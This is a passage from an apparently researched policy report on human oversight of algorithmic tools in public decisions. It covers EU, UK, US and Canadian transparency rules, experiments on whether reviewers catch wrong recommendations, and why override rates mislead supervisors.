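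Other supervisors receive less information. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents that the Act requires, but only through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or agency if necessary. Without a request, these bodies receive only notice of certain events, chiefly serious incidents that involve fundamental rights. According to the regulation's preamble, they keep any power they already had to ask an agency directly.

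Claimants have a right to be told that an agency is using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Under Article 86, they also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike older European law, this right covers decisions in which a human also took part. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may achieve little in practice because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an existing right in privacy law.

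Registration, incident reporting, Article 77 and the right to an explanation fall outside the postponed part of the Act, so they have formally applied since August 2026. The postponed part includes the duty to tell claimants about the system and Article 6, which defines "high-risk". Because that definition is postponed, it is hard to say which systems the earlier duties cover before December 2027.

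### The older rule on automated decisions

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The article seems not to apply at all if an official signs the decision.

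The EU's Court of Justice made that escape harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A German company calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans, and it argued that any decision was the bank's. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned in part that otherwise the bank wouldn't know how the score came about and the company would owe no explanation, so the customer couldn't get one from either.

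The same logic could cover a benefits agency that nearly always follows a tool's recommendation. It applies less well to a tool that summarizes evidence, since a summary doesn't point to one result. To show that officials draw strongly on a tool, a claimant would need to know how often they depart from it, which only the agency can tell her.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that providing a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Supervisors can therefore see information that is kept secret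 from a citizen, at least once the citizen has brought a case.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Their safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
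- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions.
- Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about significant decisions taken in this way, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets a minister specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

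Requiring "meaningful" human involvement is an improvement on accepting a bare signature. But if the involvement was meaningful, Article 22C does not apply, and the claimant loses the right to information and the other safeguards it provides. The agency is the first to judge whether the involvement was meaningful, and it also holds the evidence, such as how long the official spent on the file. The Home Office maintains that caseworkers decide asylum claims. A claimant who has never heard of the summary has no basis for disputing that. The data protection regulator can compel the department to supply the evidence, but it needs a reason to investigate.

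English common law instead requires decision-makers to inform themselves. In 1976 the Education Secretary ordered a newly elected council in Tameside to carry out a school reorganisation that it had campaigned against. The House of Lords held the order unlawful in a judgment reported in 1977. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

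*AI in local decision making*, by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, applies this duty to AI. A council that cannot explain the source or quality of the key inputs to a decision may struggle to defend the decision in court. For an asylum claim, the argument would be that a caseworker who reads only the summary has not taken the required reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts. The summary may leave out a relevant fact, such as an account of torture, and the department knows that 22% of the summaries it checked failed. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines the Home Office tools under public law, data protection law, the equality duty and the European Convention on Human Rights.

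Officials have always worked from summaries, and ministers could hardly function without them, but the case law on briefings doesn't help the department much. In a 2005 case about health stores, the Court of Appeal refused to treat ministers as knowing everything their civil servants know. If a briefing leaves out something that the minister is legally bound to consider, the decision can be unlawful. There seems little reason to treat an AI summary more leniently.

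A bigger obstacle is that courts let public bodies choose how far to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A caseworker who skimmed the transcript might well pass this test. The standard may be higher when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent ruling on immigration detention which suggests that the Home Secretary sometimes has a stricter duty to inquire than lawyers had thought. The case did not involve AI, but lawyers for asylum seekers could argue that refusing a claim, which may send someone back to torture, deserves at least as much care as detaining them.

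The *Tameside* duty usually concerns a single decision. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether that duty, together with equality law, could require public bodies to collect information about patterns across decisions. Equality law has already required a public body to seek such information about an automated system once. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty because they never satisfied themselves that their face-recognition software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. Nobody had shown that the software was biased, but the police had failed to find out. The vendor had kept the details of its training data secret, and the court understood the commercial reasons but held that this secrecy did not relieve the police of their duty. The ruling therefore applies even when neither the agency nor its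 supervisor has the information.

A claimant still has to go to court to enforce these duties, and getting there is the hard part. Once she is there, the duty of candour requires the department to disclose the relevant facts, even if she doesn't know what to ask for. The rules may change, because Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has adopted a project on automated decisions in the public sector.

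### The United States and Canada

Federal agencies in the United States must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. They had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

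The power to stop a system thus stays mainly inside the agency, whose chief AI officer can also waive a requirement. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB and publish summaries of waivers, along with a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Otherwise, they must be ready to show OMB how they are complying if it asks. The previous memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, but the current list of minimum practices doesn't include this requirement. The current memorandum also doesn't bind state governments, so it doesn't protect Nevada's claimants.

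Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists federal officials' judgment as well as technology that replaces it. It would probably cover a drafting tool like Nevada's. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the result. People receive notice before the decision and an explanation afterwards, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. The department must also publish information on the system's effectiveness. It must keep the right to access and test any vendor software it uses, which addresses the gap between vendor and agency. Like M-25-21, the directive is an instruction from the government to itself, and a later government can amend it without a vote in parliament.

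### What arrives without a request

| Rule | Who can act | What reaches them unasked | What they must request | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: use of a system | Reviewer | Provider's instructions, with expected accuracy | Anything about current performance | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: enforcement | Market surveillance authority | Impact assessments, reports of risks and serious incidents | Logs, technical documents, training data, source code | August 2026 for incident reports, December 2027 for most other duties |
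| EU AI Act: Article 77 | Equality and other rights bodies, under their own laws | Notice of some incidents and risks | Documents, through the market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| GDPR: Article 22 | Person affected, regulator, court | Notice of solely automated decisions and their general logic | Explanation of a particular result | 2018 |
| UK GDPR: Articles 22A to 22D | Person affected, regulator, court | Information about significant, solely automated decisions | Evidence of how far a human was involved | 5 February 2026 |
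| US: M-25-21 | Agency, OMB | Yearly inventory, waivers | Proof of compliance | April 2026 |
| Canada: directive | Department, Treasury Board | Published impact assessment and data on effectiveness | Underlying records, access for audits | 2019 |

Much of the AI Act is about information, including documents, notices and registers. Some of its provisions give information without adding a power to intervene. Article 77 gives an equality body access to files but no new power to stop a system, and Article 86 gives a claimant an explanation but not a new decision.

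A narrower criticism holds up better, which is that the information supervisors receive without asking mostly describes a system before anyone uses it or reports problems someone has already recognised. The AI Act does not require a benefits agency to tell any supervisor its rate of wrongful refusals or how often reviewers override the tool. Its closest requirement is that police forces using face recognition on recorded footage report on that use every year, but the text doesn't mention errors. Canada goes further by requiring departments to publish data on effectiveness. However, a department could comply by publishing figures on speed and cost, and a tool that nobody checks would do very well on both.

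### Asking about an unknown system

A right to request documents is of little use to a body that doesn't know the system exists. Registers are meant to solve this, but in the EU most supervisors can't see the register's entries on asylum and policing, where mistakes can harm people most. The UK requires central departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools as a matter of policy rather than statute, and the Home Office's asylum tools were missing from the public register.

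A supervisor who doesn't know a system's name can still ask an open question, such as which AI systems contributed to asylum decisions last year. But the answer depends on how the agency interprets the question, as the British exchange about AI and benefit claims showed. A better question would have revealed the department's test of AI, but the member of parliament would have had to know enough to ask it.

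The EU's new route through the market surveillance authority could help, because that authority may already know about systems unknown to an equality body. The amended Article 77 requires the two to cooperate closely and exchange information where necessary, but it does not require the authority to send a list of systems.

### The case for request-based access

There are good reasons not to send supervisors everything, including the time needed to review it. If a regulator with five analysts spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 logged decisions, the review would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly two years' work for the whole team.

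Confidentiality is also a serious concern. An asylum log may contain the names of relatives still living under the government that the claimant fled, and each extra copy could leak. Vendors have legitimate secrets as well, which is why the AI Act treats access to source code as a last resort. When information is provided on request, a supervisor can also ask for what she needs in a form she can use, and small agencies don't have to prepare reports that nobody reads.

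These arguments are strong objections to sending every log, but they barely apply to sending a short summary. An agency could report on a single page which tools and versions it uses, how many outputs it checked last quarter and how many of those were wrong. If the groups were large enough, the page would identify no claimant, and it would give the supervisor a reason to request particular logs. Reporting the error rate would cost almost nothing for an agency that already measures it, but an agency that doesn't would have to start checking outputs, which would be expensive.

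## Experiments: whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The EU's AI Act and British law both rely on reviewers noticing wrong recommendations at least some of the time. Researchers can test whether reviewers do so by randomly assigning the AI tool to some reviewers or cases. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them probably comes from the tool rather than from the people or cases in each group.

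### How far reviewers follow the advice

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran such an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how just over 500 members of the public first did sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of tool, a "generic" one that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" one that did not. The generic tool strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

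Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two of these applicants, using one of the tools or none. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers also told people using the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers are "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of tool, and the European Commission's project page describes the result similarly. According to the full paper, even when the tool graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice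 algorithm aversion. Neither summary gives the rate, so readers could wrongly infer that the professionals did whatever the tool recommended.

Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Without a tool, the professionals tended to favour women. According to the paper, the generic tool reversed this, leading them to discriminate against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer official report, is less clear on this point. In its detailed results, discrimination against men fell overall and reversed among male professionals. In both versions, the generic tool put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. A small influence can have such effects if it consistently favours the same group. Over 1,000 choices, a shift of five percentage points moves about 50 jobs or loans from one group to another.

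Nor did all that overriding lead to better choices. The professionals earned no more with a tool than without one, and without one they did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Lenders with the generic tool got back about 110 points on a loan of 100, when following every recommendation would have brought them 120. (The 120 may be too high, because the researchers did not test the tools on a separate set of applicants.)

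Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, got a very different result in an experiment with 528 Americans recruited online. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. These four had similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's advice and based its moderate level of bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés.

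Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the tool recommended only one group for a well-paid job, they chose mostly candidates from that group about 90% of the time. When the tool's bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even participants who thought the advice was poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the tool recommended only non-white candidates.

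The 90% figure is less damning than it looks because the four main candidates were about equally good, so following the tool was a harmless way to break a tie in any single selection. The harm comes from a pattern across selections, and each participant saw only two sets of résumés with biased advice. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can pass on a bias that no single case reveals, but weaker evidence about whether they would catch an obvious mistake in one file, such as a ruling that leaves out the last bus.

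A high rate of agreement can also mean that the reviewer would have made the same decision anyway. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, accounts for this by comparing judges' decisions with and without an algorithm's assessment. Judges there decide at a bail hearing whether to release someone without payment or require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and these scores determine a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly assigned to see the assessment or not. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the assessment and 69.9% without it, so seeing the assessment raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

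A second trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that judges there were much harsher than the assessment. The share of all cases in which judges required cash bail although the assessment recommended release was 52.7% when they had not seen the assessment and 46.1% when they had. Seeing it made them more lenient, but they still rejected about seven in ten of the release recommendations they saw.

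### Whether decisions get better

A judge who changes a decision after seeing the assessment may be correcting a mistake or making one. In Wisconsin, judges made wrong decisions about as often with the assessment as without it.

It takes some ingenuity to establish this, because nobody can observe how a person would have behaved if the judge had released them without bail. Count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or requires bail from someone who would have behaved. Let S be the share of all defendants who would behave if released. The error rate is then

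(released and offended) + (S − released and behaved)

The researchers can't measure S. But because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the assessment, S should be the same in both groups, and it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They can therefore tell whether the assessment changed the error rate without knowing the rate itself. A benefits agency could use the same method to compare rulings made with and without a drafting tool. It would need to check which of the claims it granted were sound, but it would not have to decide every refused claim again.

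Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that always following the assessment would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required bail unnecessarily from more people. So in this case, the judge was right to override it as often as she did. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), found tentative signs that the assessment spared women needlessly harsh decisions and made the judge stricter with high-risk men.

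Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this trial along with many non-randomised studies. They conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. They report that the assessment was followed 70% of the time in Wisconsin, but the judge agreed with it about as often without seeing it. Their conclusions are reassuring about simple risk scores in American courts, but the Wisconsin trial involved a single judge, and a score is much easier to disregard than a finished draft.

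The most encouraging result comes from a child protection trial in a Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial lasted 17 months, covered 4,681 children, and randomly selected the families for which the team could see an algorithm's score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection.

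Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 34 fewer per thousand children. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71 fewer admissions per thousand to 3 more. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals from home. The benefit is probably real, but another trial could easily find a much smaller one.

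The teams got this result by changing which children they investigated, not by following the score. They carried out no more investigations than before, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later suffered somewhat less harm.

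The workers knew what the caller had just reported, but the algorithm could not use the text of new reports. Someone read the report aloud to the team before a member looked up the score. A child with no history could get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the team to investigate. Another child could get a high score because of a long family history, even if the new report described nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

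The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. Teams that saw the score more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the report to the family's past. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, including those where the teams noted uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score didn't have to piece together a long history and could concentrate on what had changed. They treat this as suggestive, which seems right, since notes record only part of what people think.

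### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they knew that the tool did not | What the advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Germany | 1,411 professionals | Nothing about the applicants | Small shift in choices, enough to add discrimination |
| US résumés | 528 members of the public | Nothing that separated the four main candidates | Choices closely matched the tool's bias |
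| Wisconsin | One judge | What came up at the hearing | 5.6 points more agreement, same error rate |
| Utah | Judges in four counties | The arresting officer's account | Fewer demands for cash bail |
| Colorado | Teams of social workers | The caller's new report | Better choice of cases, probably less harm |

Reviewers seem to benefit a great deal from having information that the tool lacks when they check its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues limited their tools to facts that the professionals could also see, so that both would work from the same information. A professional who disagreed with the tool had no further evidence to settle the disagreement and fell back on her own preferences. The Colorado teams, by contrast, could compare the score with a report that the algorithm had never processed.

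But the Wisconsin judge had independent information too, and her error rate did not improve. Extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell which parts of it matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest it may fail to help because people who see more than the algorithm also pick up cues that predict little, such as a defendant's manner, and judge less consistently when tired.

Reviewers learn what matters by finding out how their decisions turned out. In laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told immediately whether each prediction was correct. In studies without this feedback, they did considerably worse. The European professionals complained in interviews that they could not tell whether their own choices or the tool's were right. An official who refuses a benefit claim is in the same position unless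 the claimant appeals.

Time probably matters as well. Wilson and colleagues set a four-minute limit in their résumé experiment to imitate real recruitment, and acknowledged that the time pressure might push people towards biased shortcuts. In Colorado, about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, and the benefit was concentrated in those. But the teams spent longer on harder cases, so this doesn't prove that the extra time helped. Nevada's expected five minutes per ruling is closer to the résumé experiment's limit than to the longer Colorado discussions.

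The two groups also saw the advice at different points. The Colorado teams heard the allegation before they saw the score, while the European professionals saw the grades alongside the applicants' details. People may look for evidence that fits the advice if they start with it, but treat it as one more fact to weigh if they have already taken in the evidence.

These explanations are plausible, but none of the five experiments changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. The Colorado workers had fresh information, team discussion, training and a sensible order of events all at once. The trial tested whether having the score helped, so it can't show which of these conditions made the score useful. An agency that uses the score without the team discussion can't count on the same result.

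In Nevada, a referee who held the hearing is in much the same position as the Colorado teams. A colleague who reads the draft first and opens the transcript only if something looks odd is closer to the European professionals.

### Proposed remedies

Agencies could try to make reviewers more alert by explaining each recommendation, training staff, having them judge a case before they see the advice, or planting errors for them to find. The experiments above randomised only one of these remedies, a form of training.

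In the résumé study, people took an implicit association test either before or after choosing candidates, with the order set at random. The test measures how quickly someone links a racial group with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Taking it first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, but no single comparison between the groups was statistically significant. The shift also didn't depend on what the tool recommended, so if the test had any effect, it seems to have changed people's general leanings rather than made them better at spotting bad advice. When the tool favoured candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such a shift would have made people more likely to follow its recommendations.

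The Colorado workers received more practical training before the trial began, working through examples in which the score alone would have led them to the wrong decision. This may be more useful than a general warning about bias, because it shows staff what the algorithm can't take into account. But the same trained teams handled families with and without scores, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the training.

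The AI Act requires providers to help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness is too narrow a remedy, because over-reliance also depends on how the provider designed the tool, how motivated the reviewer is and how the agency organises her work. They add that automation bias is hard to prove in court, because someone would first have to establish what the correct decision was.

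Explanations did not stop people from following a biased tool in the European experiment. Everyone with a tool could see how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, and the generic tool showed that men gained points for being men. Its users still followed it as often as others followed the fair tool, and they rated it as no less fair. Since nobody used a tool without explanations, the experiment can't show whether explanations helped a little. Earlier research that Wilson and colleagues summarise is mixed. Some studies found that explanations reduce over-reliance, but the effect depended on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

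The Colorado experiment gives only limited support for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. The teams heard the allegation first, but none had to record a view before seeing the score, and every team that saw a score saw it at the same stage. A proper test would have half of Nevada's referees write down a provisional decision before opening the draft, then compare their final rulings with those of the other half. It would also have to measure the extra time this takes, since the tool is meant to save time.

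To plant errors, an agency slips in cases where it knows the tool's output is wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. The closest equivalent in these experiments is the unsuitable fifth candidate in each set of résumés. Participants picked that candidate in 15% of the 2,300 selections, which suggests that a fair number of them weren't reading closely. The researchers left those selections out of their main analysis, so the published results describe the more attentive participants. Because the tool never recommended the unsuitable candidate, the 15% figure doesn't show how many people would have accepted that candidate on the tool's advice.

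Unlike the other remedies, planting errors would let a supervisor estimate what share of errors referees catch. If referees caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The agency would have to remove the planted rulings before they reached a claimant. It would also have to make the errors realistic, because a referee who spots a ruling about the wrong person may still not notice that a paragraph is missing.

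### Officials and their supervisors

Only the judges and the social workers in these experiments were public officials, and all of them received scores or short recommendations. None of the five experiments tested a summary of evidence or a draft ruling, where the error may be an omission.

The experiments also tested only reviewers, not supervisors who see only totals. In several of them, the totals would have misled a supervisor. She would have seen the European professionals reject about 45% of the generic tool's strongest recommendations, which looks like healthy scepticism, while the tool was making their choices more discriminatory. In Wisconsin, 75.5% agreement could look like deference, although the judge would have made the recommended decision in most cases without seeing the recommendations. In Colorado, a supervisor would have learned that high scores did not lead to more investigations,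 and might then have cancelled a tool that was probably keeping children out of hospital.

Researchers could test supervisors fairly cheaply by sending auditors or agency heads a year of invented monthly reports about a tool that becomes less accurate halfway through. Some would get only the number of cases closed and the override rate, while others would also get the errors found in a random sample. The researchers would record who suspended the tool and how many months it took them.

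## Agency data: what override rates show

Any such monthly report would probably include an override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers do not follow. The rate is easy to calculate because the software already stores both the recommendation and the final decision. It also seems to address concerns about rubber-stamping, since an official who never disagrees with a tool may not be reading the files.

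A steady rate of overrides does not prove to a supervisor that oversight is meaningful. EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and a reviewer can also override a recommendation that was right.

### Two offices with the same rate

Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a benefit, and 500 of the recommendations in each office are wrong. Reviewers in each office override 300, so both offices report an override rate of 3%.

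| | Office A | Office B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Errors corrected | 270 | 15 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 30 | 285 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 230 | 485 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 260 | 770 | 500 |

Office B would do better without its reviewers. They made 15 corrections, which is what the office could expect from picking 300 files at random, since 5% of all the recommendations are wrong.

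Each override that corrects an error removes one wrong decision, and each override of a correct recommendation adds one. If reviewers make n overrides and c of them correct errors, the number of wrong decisions changes by n − 2c. Review therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. (This assumes that both kinds of mistake matter equally. If a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful grant, reviewers who turn refusals into grants do more good than harm even if only one in ten of their overrides is right.)

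An agency head worried about rubber-stamping might set a target override rate of 6%. If Office B's reviewers met it by overriding another 300 recommendations chosen in the same way, they would correct 30 errors and overturn 570 correct recommendations in total, leaving 1,040 wrong decisions.

A low override rate is more informative than a high one because it limits how many errors reviewers could have corrected. If a supervisor knows from another source that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers override only 1%, they are missing at least four out of five errors. A high rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors, since they may be overriding correct recommendations.

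### Mistakes that leave no trace

A supervisor can't tell the two offices apart without knowing which overrides were right. Agencies learn this for only some of their decisions, and which ones depends on what they decided. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If an agency grants a benefit, a later audit may find that the claimant wasn't entitled to it. If the agency refuses, it normally closes the file, and if a wrongly refused applicant gives up, the error never appears in the data.

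When an agency detects wrongful grants more often than wrongful refusals, its data can make a fair-minded reviewer look careless. Suppose she overrides 100 refusals and 100 grants, and gets 20 wrong in each group. Audits find all 20 wrongful grants, but only two of the people she wrongly refused win an appeal. In the agency's data, her overrides of refusals then appear ten times as likely to be wrong as her overrides of grants. If her manager judges her by these figures, she will learn to refuse. The agency can avoid this by deciding a random sample of refusals again, but it has to pay for the extra work.

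### Bail judges and a risk score

Bail data also lack outcomes for defendants who stay in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate these missing outcomes in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

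These judges clearly didn't rubber-stamp the algorithm's recommendations, but the raw data don't show whether their overrides did any good. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those released in line with it, though they also had higher risk scores to begin with. Slightly more than half of all overrides detained people whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released.

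Angelova and colleagues show how much the missing outcomes for detained defendants matter. They assumed first that none of these defendants would have offended or missed court if released, and then that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

Their own method narrows this down in three steps:

1. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so differences between judges' results come from the judges rather than the defendants.
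2. Among defendants with scores up to a certain cutoff, some judges release more people than others. Suppose that judges who release 80% of them see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%. (These numbers are invented.)
3. That 14% estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm alone had decided and released everyone up to the cutoff. The researchers choose the cutoff at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as a particular judge, and compare the two misconduct rates.

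Holding the release rate fixed matters because a lenient judge will see more misconduct even if she is excellent at judging risk. It also accounts for people in jail, because if the number of releases stays the same, each extra person who is released and misbehaves has taken the place of someone who would have behaved.

On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. For every 1,000 people released, about 24 more committed misconduct, and 24 others stayed in jail who would not have committed any. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

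The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A supervisor comparing their override rates could not have told them apart.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

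The estimates depend on extending the line correctly and on judges caring only about misconduct, the only aim the law allows them. The results changed little when the researchers tried other ways of extending the line and other definitions of misconduct. But the researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to be reliable. A chief judge could learn that about six of her 62 judges improve on the algorithm, but not which ones.

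The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial did better than the assessment would have done alone. The two findings are compatible because a tool can rank people well by risk and still set the cutoff for bail in the wrong place. The Wisconsin assessment called for bail too often, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in release rates by matching the algorithm's rate to each judge's.

### Why override rates rise and fall

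Judges may override an algorithm more or less often even when the quality of its recommendations hasn't changed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A supervisor watching the override rate would have seen it fall and then rise again, and might have looked for a fault in the software.

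A recommendation can also change how much blame an official risks by making a decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. One explanation is that judges who follow a lenient recommendation can point to it if the release goes badly. If so, judges may agree with a recommendation because it protects them, whether or not they think it is accurate.

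Staff sometimes override more because they have more resources to allocate. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied homelessness services in St. Louis in *Budgeting Discretion*. Caseworkers there place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers inferred the usual placement rule from past data and counted departures from it as overrides. When places opened up in one type of housing, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

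Pokharel and colleagues also model a caseworker who can make only a limited number of overrides. Suppose she has one left and two cases to go. Overriding in the second case has a 50% chance of achieving nothing and otherwise brings an average gain of 8. Keeping the override is therefore worth 4, so she should use it on the first case only if it would gain more than 4. If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold would be 40 and she would override in the same cases. In this model, the override rate is therefore the same whether overrides do a little good or a lot.

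Some evidence even suggests that a high override rate is a bad sign. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

Poland had the opposite pattern, with hardly any overrides. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software used a simple points system based on eight facts from the person's record and 16 answers that a counsellor entered during an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and employment programmes.

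Counsellors had the final say, but they changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to early ministry data reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. In the same data, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how and had seen a reason to. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, give a less precise figure, below 4%.

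The software made it easier to accept a profile than to change it, and the ministry's monitoring discouraged overrides. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed a profile. A warning highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded every change, which the ministry could then check. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a change. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question.

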